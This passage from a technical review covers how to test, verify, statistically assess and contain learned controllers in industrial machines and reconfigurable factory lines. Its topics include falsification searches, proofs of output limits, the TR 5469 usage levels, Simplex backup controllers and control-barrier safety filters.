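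*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4 that a simple pass/fail result would not show. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2, a margin of −0.2, so the search has found a violation.

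In their system, a large language model chooses each new input using the signal names, the earlier results and the time when the margin was smallest. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and for six it typically found a violation on the first try. Signal names can help the model, since a name like "throttle" is a strong hint about how to make a car go too fast. However, the test systems were not specifically learned controllers, and a neural network's mistakes may have little to do with the names of its signals.

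The benchmark in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) covers nine simulated systems, including the eight that Yusuf and Gaaloul compared in 2025. Each has a traditional controller and one or more trained by reinforcement learning. The team first ran 100 random simulations of each system. On the hard safety requirement, which a controller must never break, the traditional controllers did as well as or better than the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. But the random inputs were too gentle a test, because every system had at least one controller that never broke the requirement.

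The team then tried four search algorithms, giving each one 30 attempts per controller and up to 300 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeeded against a car's fuel controller, which had to keep the ratio of air to fuel within 20 per cent of its target. The learned versions are named after their training algorithms.

| Fuel controller | Nelder-Mead search | CMA-ES search | Simulated annealing | SOAR search |
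|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Learned (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of search algorithm can change which controllers pass a test. Simulated annealing found failures in the traditional controller but in none of the three learned ones. Nelder-Mead found none in the traditional controller but broke two of the learned ones. It needed about seven simulations on average to break the PPO version, while simulated annealing and SOAR each ran some 9,000 without breaking it. None of the four algorithms broke the DDPG version, which may be sound or may have a weakness they missed. Search tools have improved since 2021, but a search that finds no failure still can't show which is true.

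The same doubt affects the comparison by Yusuf and Gaaloul. One search tool broke seven of eight requirements in traditional controllers but only five in learned ones. On the steam condenser, it took 0.2 seconds to break the traditional controller and an average of 73.9 seconds to break four learned versions. Yusuf and Gaaloul take this as a sign that the tool works poorly on AI, but it may also mean that the learned controllers were better. In the benchmark by Song and colleagues, all four searches broke the traditional condenser controller at once and never broke the learned ones. Their requirement allowed a pressure band twice as wide, which may be why their learned controllers passed. For the condenser, at least, the results of both studies favour the learned controllers.

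Every violation that a search finds is worth keeping, because engineers can replay it against each later version of the controller.

### Proving a limit

A mathematical proof covers every input in a range, including those that no test has tried. Take a tiny network that sets the cut-off of the filling valve from two readings, the detergent's thickness *t* and the supply pressure *p*, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

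a = max(0, t − p)

b = max(0, t + p − 1)

cut-off = 490 + 3a + 2b

Suppose engineers want to prove that the cut-off never exceeds 494 millilitres. For any readings, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so the cut-off is at most 490 + 3 + 2 = 495. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which can't happen.

The solution is to split the pressure range at 0.5. If the pressure is at most 0.5, *b* is at most 0.5 and the cut-off is at most 494. If the pressure is at least 0.5, *a* is at most 0.5 and the cut-off is at most 493.5. These cases cover every possible reading, so the proof is complete.

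The example with two readings needed one split. With 30 sensors, splitting each range once gives about a billion cases, and a real network has thousands of quantities like *a* and *b*. Better methods split only where they need to, but proofs remain difficult. Song and colleagues note that researchers have usually tried such proofs on simple examples, and according to TR 5469, a formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

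Limiting the controller's commands also doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave. To prove that a tank never overflows, engineers start with all the levels it might have, calculate every command the network could give at those levels, and use the tank's equations to work out all the levels that could follow. They repeat this for each time step. The calculation rounds the range of levels outwards a little at each step, so after many steps it may include an overflow that could never happen. The result also depends on the equations, so the proof doesn't cover a sticking valve if the equations leave that out.

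For a small network with frozen parameters, however, a computer can repeat the whole proof after every update. A small learned controller that adjusts only a few numbers may therefore be a better choice for a machine than a large one that performs slightly better.

### Letting the AI advise first

Before a controller runs a machine, it can work alongside the operators and only suggest commands, as the AI at Yokkaichi did for about six months. The controller uses real readings, and operators can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the machine. The trial can also show whether operators understand the suggestions, which a simulator can't.

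The advisory trial can still miss errors that build up. Suppose the AI always suggests opening a valve slightly too far, which would raise the liquid by 1 millimetre every 15 minutes. While an operator controls the valve, the level stays right and the AI's suggestions look almost identical to the operator's settings. Once the AI takes over, the level rises 32 millimetres in an eight-hour shift. A well-trained controller would probably correct the rising level, but the trial does not test this.

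Agreement with operators is also an imperfect measure, because they may reject a good suggestion that is unfamiliar or accept a bad one when they are tired. It helps to record the reason for each rejection and later check in the simulator what the suggestion would have done.

### What failure-free hours can show

After the AI takes control, each hour without a failure is evidence, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each is independent of the others. The probability of running for *n* hours without one is

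e^(−rn)

A long run without failures is unlikely if the true failure rate is high. Testers usually rule out any rate that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. If failures occur at a rate *r*, the chance of none in a run of length *n* is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

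| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on failures per hour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (the 35-day run at Yokkaichi) | 0.0036 | up to one failure in 280 hours |
| 35,040 (four years) | 0.00009 | up to one failure in about 16 months |
| 3 million (about 340 years) | 0.000001 | up to one failure in a million hours |

The door function in the detergent cell needs performance level *d*, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that a controller achieves this would take 3 million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years, and no plant can wait that long. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

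Pooling hours from identical machines helps, since a hundred of them would collect 3 million hours in less than three and a half years. But the machines must run the same software version and do similar work, and they soon stop being identical if each keeps learning from its own data. Their failures may also not be independent, because a flaw in the shared software could affect all of them in the same week if they receive the same unusual raw material.

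The assumption of constant conditions is just as weak. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi lasted from mid-January to late February, so it included no hot weather. The 840 hours may also not count as 840 separate trials. If a plant receives a new batch of raw material each week, and its controller either copes with a batch or doesn't, five weeks without a failure are only five trials. A controller that fails on 45 per cent of batches still has a 5 per cent chance of coping with five in a row, so the run rules out only higher failure rates. According to TR 5469, such statistics are valid only if the test conditions are sufficiently similar to those in production.

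Targeted tests reduce the hours needed. Suppose a hazard arises only when the supply voltage dips, about once in 1,000 hours. Engineers could wait 3 million hours for some 3,000 dips, or cause them on a test bench. If the controller handles them all, its chance of failing in a dip is below one in 1,000, and multiplying by the frequency of dips gives less than one failure in a million hours. TR 5469 likewise suggests including rare but serious events in the test data more often than they occur in reality. The calculation covers only the hazards somebody has thought of, so engineers still need normal running time to find the others.

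### After an update

These hours are evidence for only one version of the controller. Yokogawa introduced a new version after the 35-day run, so strictly the count restarted in April 2022. Any later change to the model would make the four-year figure too optimistic for the version running today. The existing interlocks were also active throughout, so the hours are evidence for the controller and interlocks together.

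How much of the old version's record still applies after an update depends on what changed. Engineers can run both versions on a year of recorded readings and compare their commands. If the commands differ in only 2 per cent of cases, the old record remains useful for the rest, and new tests can concentrate on that 2 per cent. But different commands lead the plant into different conditions, so the old record never fully applies to the new version.

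Frequent retraining makes the problem much worse. A controller that the plant retrains every night never collects more than 24 hours of operation, so even if it never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.125 per hour, or one failure in eight hours. The plant could instead test the retraining procedure as a whole. If 1,000 nightly versions each get through their day without failing, the share of versions that fail is probably below 0.3 per cent. This is reasonable if future nights resemble past ones, but it still allows a failure about once every 11 months.

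### Keeping the learned part out of the safety function

The simplest way to deal with these numbers is to keep the safety function separate from the controller, as designers of conventional machines already do. If the capping head's safety function covers every dangerous movement, the limit for level *d* applies to that function and not to the learned controller. The controller then needs only enough testing to protect the product and the equipment, and 840 clean hours may be plenty.

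TR 5469 grades uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function. Its example scheme allows a system to keep learning in service only at the level furthest from that function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions within a safety function | No |
| A2 | Supports a safety function without making its decisions, for example by diagnosing faults | No |
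| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function | No |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Possible |

A second scale sorts the AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards, and class II covers AI that needs additional methods. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III. At level D the class does not matter, because the existing standards apply to the conventional safety function and the AI cannot interfere with it.

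Level C is easy to mistake for level D. Suppose a learned tuner speeds up the detergent line and has no connection to the door function. The faster line jams every ten minutes instead of a few times a shift, and each time an operator reaches in to clear it. Exposure to the hazard is now frequent, so the door function needs level *e* instead of *d*. To claim level D, the plant would also have to limit how much the tuner can change how often the line jams.

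### Approving changes in advance

The other reply is to assess a range of changes before the machine goes into service, with a test for each. TR 5469 calls this a model change protocol and places it in the safety planning, where engineers list the events that could trigger a change and the action each one requires. For the detergent cell, it might look like this:

| Change | Approved range | Test before release |
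|---|---|---|
| Tuner moves the cut-off | 485 to 498 millilitres | Software checks the range, then an independent scale weighs the next 20 bottles |
| Plant retrains the filling network | Same sensors, products and network size | Replay all hazard scenarios and past violations, repeat the proof of the output limit, and compare with the previous version |
| Plant adds a sensor or a thicker product | None | New risk assessment |

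Approving a range of changes in advance lets engineers do the difficult thinking once, without time pressure from production. But they can only approve a range they understand. Limits on a cut-off are easy to justify, but "the same network with different weights" covers an enormous variety of behaviour, so its approval depends almost entirely on the tests.

Those tests will sometimes pass a bad version. Suppose one retrained version in ten is bad, and the tests catch 95 per cent of the bad ones. With nightly retraining, about two bad versions a year still reach the machine. With weekly retraining, about one does every four years. If engineers adjust the training until a version passes, reusing the same scenarios also makes the tests less informative, so some scenarios should stay hidden from whoever does the training. Plants should therefore retrain only when the expected gain justifies the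 risk of letting a bad version through, and keep the previous version ready to reload.

### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 notes that some existing safety standards explicitly forbid AI, while the mature ones do not yet cover it. The report does not fill this gap by itself. The certification company Nemko points out that a technical report offers guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, so a manufacturer cannot use TR 5469 to demonstrate compliance as it can with ISO 13849.

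ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions around AI. BSI adds that it will consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

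ISO/IEC's project for the requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, dates from May 2024. The examples were still a committee draft when their comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and a technical specification normally needs another vote after that stage. Until the series is complete, a manufacturer that wants to use a learned model in a safety function has to agree its own test criteria with whoever assesses the machine.

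## How is safety re-established when a line changes its own layout?

A retrained controller stays on the machine where engineers tested it. When software rearranges a line, the machines stay the same, but the gaps, distances and connections between them change. In *Demonstration of safety on digitally networked machines and installations in transformable factories*, from the German workplace safety standards commission KAN, three researchers at the country's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health point out that under existing safety standards, engineers are expected to finish configuring a system before anyone approves it.

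### Why safe modules can make an unsafe line

Each module of a line can carry its own CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, but these marks do not automatically cover the whole line. *Safety on modular machines* (Popper, Blügel and colleagues, 2018) explains that linked modules need a joint assessment if they work as one unit and an event in one can create a hazard in another. Its example is a docking station that passes workpieces between the end of a line and a transport vehicle at SmartFactoryKL, a demonstration factory in Germany. The station is not dangerous in itself, so it has no gate. But someone could have reached through it into the next module, so the engineers added a protective tunnel.

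New crushing points, like the 440-millimetre gap beside the replaced labelling unit, arise in the same way. Stopping distances can change too. Suppose a robot at the end of the detergent line packs bottles into cartons behind a fence. Opening the fence door stops the robot, and the door is 800 millimetres from the nearest point the robot's tool can reach. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, assumes people walk at 1,600 millimetres a second. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person covers 480 millimetres in that time, so the door is far enough away.

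The plant then replaces the robot's suction tool with a motorised gripper for spray bottles. The gripper is 150 millimetres longer, which cuts the distance to 650 millimetres. It is also heavier, so the robot needs 0.45 seconds to stop, during which a person covers 720 millimetres. The extra length alone would have been safe (480 is less than 650), and so would the extra weight alone (720 is less than 800). With both changes, a person can reach the gripper while it is still moving.

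A new layout can also block an escape route. For example, the planning software might place a pallet rack in the gap a technician would use to step back from a moving arm. If an injury would be serious but people are rarely exposed, losing the escape route raises the required performance level from *c* to *d*, even though the safety function is unchanged.

Safety signals can end up at the wrong machine after a layout change. An emergency-stop button often stops one section of a line, so if the planner moves the capping station to another section, the nearest button may still stop the section the station came from. SmartFactoryKL's engineers dealt with a version of this problem. When a transport vehicle enters a section of their line, the system automatically adds it to that section's emergency-stop loop, according to *Modular safety concept increases flexibility in plant conversion* from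 the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Wireless signals also need protection against manipulation, and BAuA's *Requirements for safety technology in context of Industry 4.0* found that methods for assessing safety and IT security together were still at a very early stage.

### Too many layouts to check one by one

Six modules can be arranged in 720 sequences, or 151,200 if the six can be chosen from ten (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5). Checking one layout an hour around the clock would take about 17 years. Popper and colleagues report that engineers who build modular machines currently assess every possible variant in advance. This works for a machine with a few options, but engineers cannot predict which layouts a plant will need if it takes unusual orders. Assessing each layout only when the plant needs it is also slow. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Innovation project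 AutoS²*, the time that experts spend on manual assessments often cancels out the time that automatic reconfiguration saves.

Checking pairs of neighbouring modules takes far less work than checking whole layouts. Ten modules form only 90 ordered pairs, which take 90 hours to check at one pair an hour. But pairwise checks miss hazards that build up across several modules. Suppose each module takes 30 milliseconds to pass a stop signal to the next. A person walks 48 millimetres in that time, which might be acceptable at every interface. After five handovers, the last module receives the signal 150 milliseconds late, and the person has walked 240 millimetres.

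*Smart Safety* (Burchardt, Sprenger and colleagues, 2019) describes how safety is checked between neighbouring modules. One module at SmartFactoryKL has a robot, a conveyor, a transfer gate and a safety door. A decision tree covers the possible combinations of speeds and of open or closed gates and doors. The module is safe on its own in only two combinations. Five others need a further check, such as when the conveyor runs with the transfer gate open and safety depends on the module next to it. The software then has to know how both conveyors are built and compare their speeds. A camera also checks that the transport vehicle has docked the right way round.

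SmartFactoryKL described these "safety agents" as AI algorithms, but in the white paper they follow decision trees that experts write in advance. This is an advantage because an engineer can read every branch. Burchardt and colleagues present the trees as a worked example rather than a measured trial, and acknowledge that IEC 61508 advises against AI methods and dynamic reconfiguration at SIL 2 and above, which includes anything that needs level *d*.

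### One robot cell gets a new gripper

Two designs together cover most of what a plant would have to do to re-establish safety. Popper and colleagues automate the checks that follow when a module connects. Siegert, Krispin and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Approach for the Automation and Acceleration of the CE-Conformity Process*, add a database of approved arrangements and a simulation. A plant could combine the two to check the packing robot's new gripper.

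The manufacturer first certifies the gripper and publishes a safety profile in the gripper's digital record. The profile contains guarantees, for example that the jaws lose power when a stop signal arrives and that this function fails dangerously no more than four times in 10 million hours. It also lists the assumptions on which the guarantees depend. When a technician attaches the gripper, the software identifies it, reads the profile, works out what the gripper is connected to, and checks whether the cell meets each assumption.

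| Assumption in the gripper's profile | What the cell provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can carry at least 6 kg | 10 kg | Pass |
| A fence keeps people away while the jaws have power | Fence with a door | Pass |
| The stop signal arrives within 50 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds | Pass |
| The door function reaches at least level *d* | 9 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which is level *d* | Pass |
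| Nobody can reach the gripper before the robot stops | 650 mm available, 720 mm needed | Fail |

The door function's total consists of one failure for the switch, one for the logic, three for the robot's drive and four for the gripper.

Because one check has failed, the software does not release the cell, and an engineer takes over. The engineer could move the door or lock it until the robot has stopped, but instead limits the robot's speed so that it stops within 0.35 seconds. In that time a person covers 560 millimetres, less than the 650 available. The speed limit must itself be a safety function, because otherwise production software might raise the speed again.

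The software next looks for hazards that no profile lists, using a digital model of the whole cell. Of the published proposals, *SQUADfps* (2021) goes furthest, proposing to generate a new risk assessment from such a model after every reconfiguration, along with an analysis of what could go wrong with the product. In the design by Siegert and colleagues, a simulated person moves around a digital twin as if "trying to get hurt", while a physics engine calculates the force of each collision. In the packing cell, the simulated person might put a hand through the opening where the cartons leave. The suction tool never came near it, but the longer gripper does. The gripper's manufacturer couldn't have known about the opening, because it is part of the fence. The engineer covers the opening with a tunnel.

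A safety expert then reviews the result. Siegert and colleagues require this step because their tools can show that an arrangement is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe.

The last step makes sure that the approved safety function is the one running. In Popper and colleagues' approach, the assessment service sends the safety controller a digital key, which lists the sensors and drives involved and the performance level they achieve. The controller checks that it can reach every device on the list, runs the safety functions, adds the measured signal times and sends the key back for a final check. The service releases the cell only after that check. This exchange would catch an emergency-stop button connected to the wrong section. Siegert and colleagues also keep a manual inspection for mistakes such as a wrongly attached wire or a missing earth connection.

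The plant stores the approved arrangement. If it switches back to the suction tool and refits the gripper a month later, the software finds an exact match, and a person only has to confirm that the cell has been built as recorded. Fitting the same gripper to another robot requires a new check, because the door may be closer to that robot.

Popper and colleagues implemented their concept in the demonstration factory, where modules can join or leave while the rest of the line runs. Siegert and colleagues applied theirs to a digital model of a modular robot on a mobile base. The robot needed three more modules for an assembly task, and the database contained no comparable arrangement, so the operators had to carry out a full conventional assessment. When a worker later removed one module, the software identified the result as a reduced version of the approved robot with the same protection,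 and only the approval and paperwork remained. The method therefore saves time on repeats and simplifications, but little on the first use of a new arrangement. Siegert and colleagues had not yet measured the savings.

Smaller doesn't always mean safer, either. In another of their examples, a mechanical stop limits how far one joint can turn, and a sensor monitors the space the robot can reach. If someone replaces that joint with one without a stop, the robot can reach past the monitored space.

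A plant could avoid most of these checks by letting its software choose only from layouts that people have already approved. *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (2021) applies this idea to the safety system itself, with the machine selecting a pre-certified safety configuration to match the operator's skill. Opening a maintenance gate might then not stop the machine for a specialist, though it would for anyone else. Protection would depend on the machine identifying the person correctly, and a colleague who followed the specialist through the gate would be unprotected.

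### Planning around the hazard

Software by Bassam Massouh, a researcher at University West in Sweden, plans the work so that people and hazards do not meet, rather than only checking whether a layout is safe. *Safe and reconfigurable manufacturing* (Massouh, Danielsson and colleagues, 2024) describes how each robot, machine and operator has a list of skills, such as "load" or "machine". Each skill is listed with the space it occupies, its hazards, the level of risk, and the kinds of skill those hazards can harm.

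When the software plans a step for a workpiece, it checks for high-risk hazards and for vulnerable skills in an overlapping space. It then reserves those skills for the same period so that no other plan can send someone there. For example, while a robot is loading a machine, the software won't assign the operator to prepare the next part beside it, but the operator can still do other work.

Massouh and colleagues tested the logic on a computer model of a cell in which an operator prepares a part, a robot loads it and a machine processes it. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a model can reach, and compared a machine that is dangerous to the operator with a safer replacement. In both cases the software derived the restrictions from the new machine's data, and nobody rewrote the control logic.

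The checker found 16 reachable states with the dangerous machine and 20 with the safer one, out of 200. Each of the two parts is at one of five stages (waiting, three working stages or finished), which gives 25 combinations. Multiplying these by the eight ways in which the robot, operator and machine can each be free or booked gives 200. With the dangerous machine, the two parts are never both in work, which rules out nine of the 25 combinations and leaves 16. With the safer machine, four of those nine become possible, because the operator can prepare one part, or the robot can load it, while the machine processes the other. This is a real gain, though the example is very small.

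The paper's formal safety requirement also seems to contain a mistake. It should forbid the operator from preparing part A while the robot loads part B, and the reverse. As printed, it forbids only the two situations occurring at the same time. That is impossible because each part would be at two stages at once, so every possible controller would meet the requirement. The main result still holds because the count of reachable states doesn't depend on this formula and excludes the unsafe combinations.

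The method keeps conventional protection in place. The safety PLC remains, and sensors still trigger a stop if the operator enters the robot's space unplanned. The method covers only cells that make separate items, so it would not suit a chemical process.

Massouh's doctoral dissertation built on this work. According to University West's *Safety-aware AI could enable the next generation of flexible manufacturing* (2026), it also includes a tool that shows safety engineers the possible risks of a set-up before production starts, but a person makes the final decision. Simulations of parts of the system showed better productivity and predictability and safer cooperation than traditional safety methods, though the university's account gives no figures. Massouh considers the technology close to industrial use but says it needs more testing and development first.

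### A risk model that follows the layout

BAuA and the University of Stuttgart investigated which risk-analysis methods can handle a line that keeps changing. *From Classical to Advanced Risk Methods* (Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's demonstrator, a set of small 3D-printed boxes with screens, each representing a machine in a circuit-board factory. A user arranges them on a table, and an overhead camera reads a marker on each box. Software then works out the layout and builds a new risk model from it.

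The simplest models are fault trees, which show how individual failures combine into a larger one. Suppose two mounting machines each have a 2 per cent chance of failing during a shift, independently of each other. If both do the same job, the job fails only if both machines fail, which has a 0.04 per cent chance. If someone rearranges the line so that each machine mounts a different part, one failure is enough to stop the job. The chance of that is about 4 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher, even though the machines have not changed.

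Fault trees take seconds to calculate and need little data, but they can't represent processes that run in parallel. Petri nets, which follow parts as they move through the line, can represent these processes and take minutes. The most detailed method, probabilistic model checking, can follow an error as it spreads, for example by estimating the chance that a soldering fault overheats a board and creates a burn hazard. It takes minutes to hours, requires specialists, and needs probabilities for every step. A line that changes every hour may therefore have to rely on a simpler model. The team recommends combining the methods.

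The demonstrator shows that software can rebuild a risk model from a picture of the layout, but not that the model's numbers would be right in a factory. The boxes only play animations, and a user sets their reliability to low, medium or high with a dial. The camera also recognises only boxes with markers, so a pallet left between two machines would not appear in the model.

### The hazards that nobody described

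The missing pallet illustrates the main objection to automated assessment, that software finds only hazards someone has already modelled. Suppose the new gripper occasionally squeezes a spray bottle too hard, and detergent drips onto the walkway outside the fence. Every check would still pass, because the gripper's profile lists forces and stopping times, and the simulation models people colliding with things but not slipping.

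People miss hazards too. In their literature review, Morozov and colleagues say it is impossible to identify every failure scenario and argue that assessments should concentrate on the most likely and most dangerous ones. Siegert and colleagues suggest that software might eventually do better than a human expert. This is plausible for known hazards, because software doesn't get tired or skip a line on a list. But none of these studies compared the two on the same layouts. A fair test would hide known hazards in a set of layouts and count how many the software and the experts each find.

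The usual reply to the objection is that a person should review new combinations, but designs differ in how far they follow it. The concept by Popper and colleagues requires a person to assess an arrangement only when the automatic check fails, so nobody may ever look at the dripping gripper. Siegert and colleagues send every new arrangement to an expert, who might notice the wet floor. Expert review takes longer, but it is needed only for the layouts the plant wants to use, not for all 151,200 possible ones. At two hours each, five new layouts a week would take ten hours. At night, when no expert is available, the software would have to choose among layouts that someone has already reviewed.

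The value of the review depends on the reviewer. Siegert and colleagues note that the person who declares a machine's conformity needs no specific formal qualification. In modular process plants, operators have to do some of the safety work, and Pelzer, Klose and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conducive Design for Safety in Modular Plants* that they need assistance systems to do it. An operator who relies entirely on such a system will tend to miss the same hazards it does, so the plant also has to train its reviewers and have them walk around the new layout before the line starts.

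## Can runtime safeguards contain a controller that cannot be fully verified?

A runtime safeguard works during production, after engineers have tested a retrained controller or inspected a new layout. When the complex controller proposes a command, a simpler mechanism that engineers have checked separately releases it, limits it, replaces it or stops the machine. The safety case rests mainly on the simpler mechanism, so nobody has to prove that the complex controller is always right.

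*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for this division because formal proofs scale badly to large learned models. Its research agenda deals mainly with vehicles, drones and robots, but the same reasoning applies to a filling line. The safeguard still needs a definition of "safe" for the machine, and a more capable controller does not make that definition easier to write.

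### Fixed limits

The simplest safeguards are fixed limits and interlocks. In the detergent cell, the tuner can't move the cut-off outside 485 to 498 millilitres, and opening the door cuts the power to the capping head. Similar safeguards surrounded the AI at Yokkaichi. An engineer can check rules like these by reading them.

Some machines have built-in safety rules. The UR10e, a commercial robot arm, has an internal safety controller that can interrupt a task when the motor current passes a threshold or the arm strays from its path, as *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes.

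A fixed limit ignores the state of the process, though. In a tank that can safely fill to 5.0 metres, adding 0.18 metres is harmless at 2 metres but causes an overflow at 4.9. A limit low enough to be safe near the top would make filling very slow at lower levels. An interlock that closes the inlet at 5.0 metres wouldn't prevent the overflow either, because liquid keeps flowing while the valve closes.

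### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi proposed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) for plants whose managers were afraid to update their software. In one of their scenarios, researchers had found better settings for a process and demonstrated them on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install them because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

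The usual way to make computers reliable was to run the same program on three of them and take the majority result. That protects against a broken computer but not against a programming error, which all three copies share. It also makes updates awkward. If one computer gets the new version, the other two outvote it, and if two get it, any bug they share determines the majority result.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes Simplex as a combination of a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module. The module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

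The module has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose the tank's level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second, the module checks it every 5 seconds, and the backup can only close an inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds. In the worst case, the level rises 10 centimetres before the next check and another 20 while the valve closes. To keep the level from exceeding 5 metres, the module has to switch at 4.7 metres. Installing a faster valve would raise this threshold, but improving the AI would not.

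Sha and colleagues also had to protect the backup from a faulty application program, which might overwrite the backup's memory or use up all the processor's time. In their design, the application program has its own memory and communicates with the rest of the system only through the backup, which can have higher priority on the processor. They demonstrated the idea on a computer balancing an upright pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the new controller, but the bugs could not make the balancing worse than before. A pendulum has simple, well-known physics, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how hard it is to design a backup for a chemical plant.

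*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify trust in the backup. Engineers can verify the backup, the monitor and the switch in advance, or the software can check the backup's plan while the machine runs. Before releasing a command, the software predicts where the command would lead and checks whether the backup could bring the machine to safety from there. If so, it stores the backup's plan and releases the command. Otherwise, it drops the command and carries out the plan it stored one step earlier, which has already passed the check.

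Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that this second approach is safe even if nobody has verified either controller. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends instead on the check and its model of the machine being correct.

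Robot researchers use the same principle, with a stopped robot as the safe state. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a robot arm with a learned controller and no safeguard had a dangerous collision with a simulated person in about 20 per cent of episodes. Adding a large penalty for collisions did not improve training. With the safeguard there were no dangerous collisions, and the arm reached its goal in 65 per cent of episodes, about as often as without it. In about 10 per cent of episodes the person walked into the stationary arm, which counted as safe in the experiment.

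### Altering a command as little as possible

A switch is abrupt because the AI goes from full control to none at once. A safety filter leaves the AI in control but changes any command that would bring the machine too close to a limit. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) describes filters that change a command only as much as the constraints require.

Return to the tank, which may fill to 5.0 metres and now stands at 4.6. Its margin is 0.4 metres. The filter uses this rule at each step:

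allowed rise ≤ ¼ × (5.0 − level)

The AI proposes a rise of 0.18 metres. A quarter of the margin is 0.10 metres, so the filter reduces the rise to 0.10. It would have let a proposed rise of 0.06 through unchanged. After the step the level is 4.7 metres and the margin 0.3, so the next rise may be at most 0.075 metres. Each maximum rise leaves three-quarters of the margin, so the level approaches 5.0 metres but never reaches it.

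Now suppose the sensor reads 0.15 metres too low. The true level is still 4.6 metres, but the filter receives 4.45 and computes a margin of 0.55. The AI keeps proposing 0.18 metres.

| Step | Level on the sensor before the step (m) | Rise the filter allows (m) | True level after the step (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.14 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 0.10 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 0.08 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 4.77 | 0.06 | 4.98 |
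| 5 | 4.83 | 0.04 | 5.02 |

The tank passes its limit on the fifth step, while the sensor still reads less than 4.9 metres. If the steps continue, the true level approaches 5.15 metres. Every decision followed the rule, and the filter's log would contain no violations.

The cure is to subtract the largest expected measurement error from the margin:

allowed rise ≤ ¼ × (5.0 − 0.15 − level)

With the faulty sensor, the filter now computes a margin of 0.40 metres and correctly allows 0.10. But a tank with a perfect sensor now never fills beyond 4.85 metres, a loss of 3 per cent of its height. The correction also fails if the sensor's error grows beyond 0.15 metres, so someone still has to calibrate it.

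The quarter is a tuning choice. If the filter allowed the whole margin in one step, the AI could fill at full speed until just below the top, but the faulty sensor would then cause an overflow on the third step instead of the fifth. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a filter for industrial systems in which a single parameter sets how strongly it intervenes. Its guarantee assumes outside disturbances stay within known bounds. The design also includes a faster, learned approximation of the filter, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version, so a plant that uses the approximation reintroduces a learned component into its safeguard without that guarantee.

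Disturbances matter even in the simple tank. Suppose a leaking valve adds 0.02 metres in every step, whatever the AI commands. When the margin has shrunk to 0.08 metres, the leak uses up the whole allowance, which is a quarter of the margin. Beyond that point only draining the tank would satisfy the rule, and if the tank has no drain pump, it will overflow. These filters therefore require that the machine has at least one permitted command at every point in the safe region. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* identifies the difficulty of finding a function with this property as the method's main drawback. For a tank the function is the distance to the rim, but for a robot arm with seven joints it is far from obvious.

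Filters can also keep a machine from finishing its task. If a transport vehicle's controller always drives straight at its target and a pallet is in the way, the filter prevents the collision, but the vehicle stays in front of the pallet until someone moves one of them. In simulations in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many paths ended this way at the edge of an obstacle. After the researchers trained the controller and the filter together, the paths reached the target and still avoided the obstacles.

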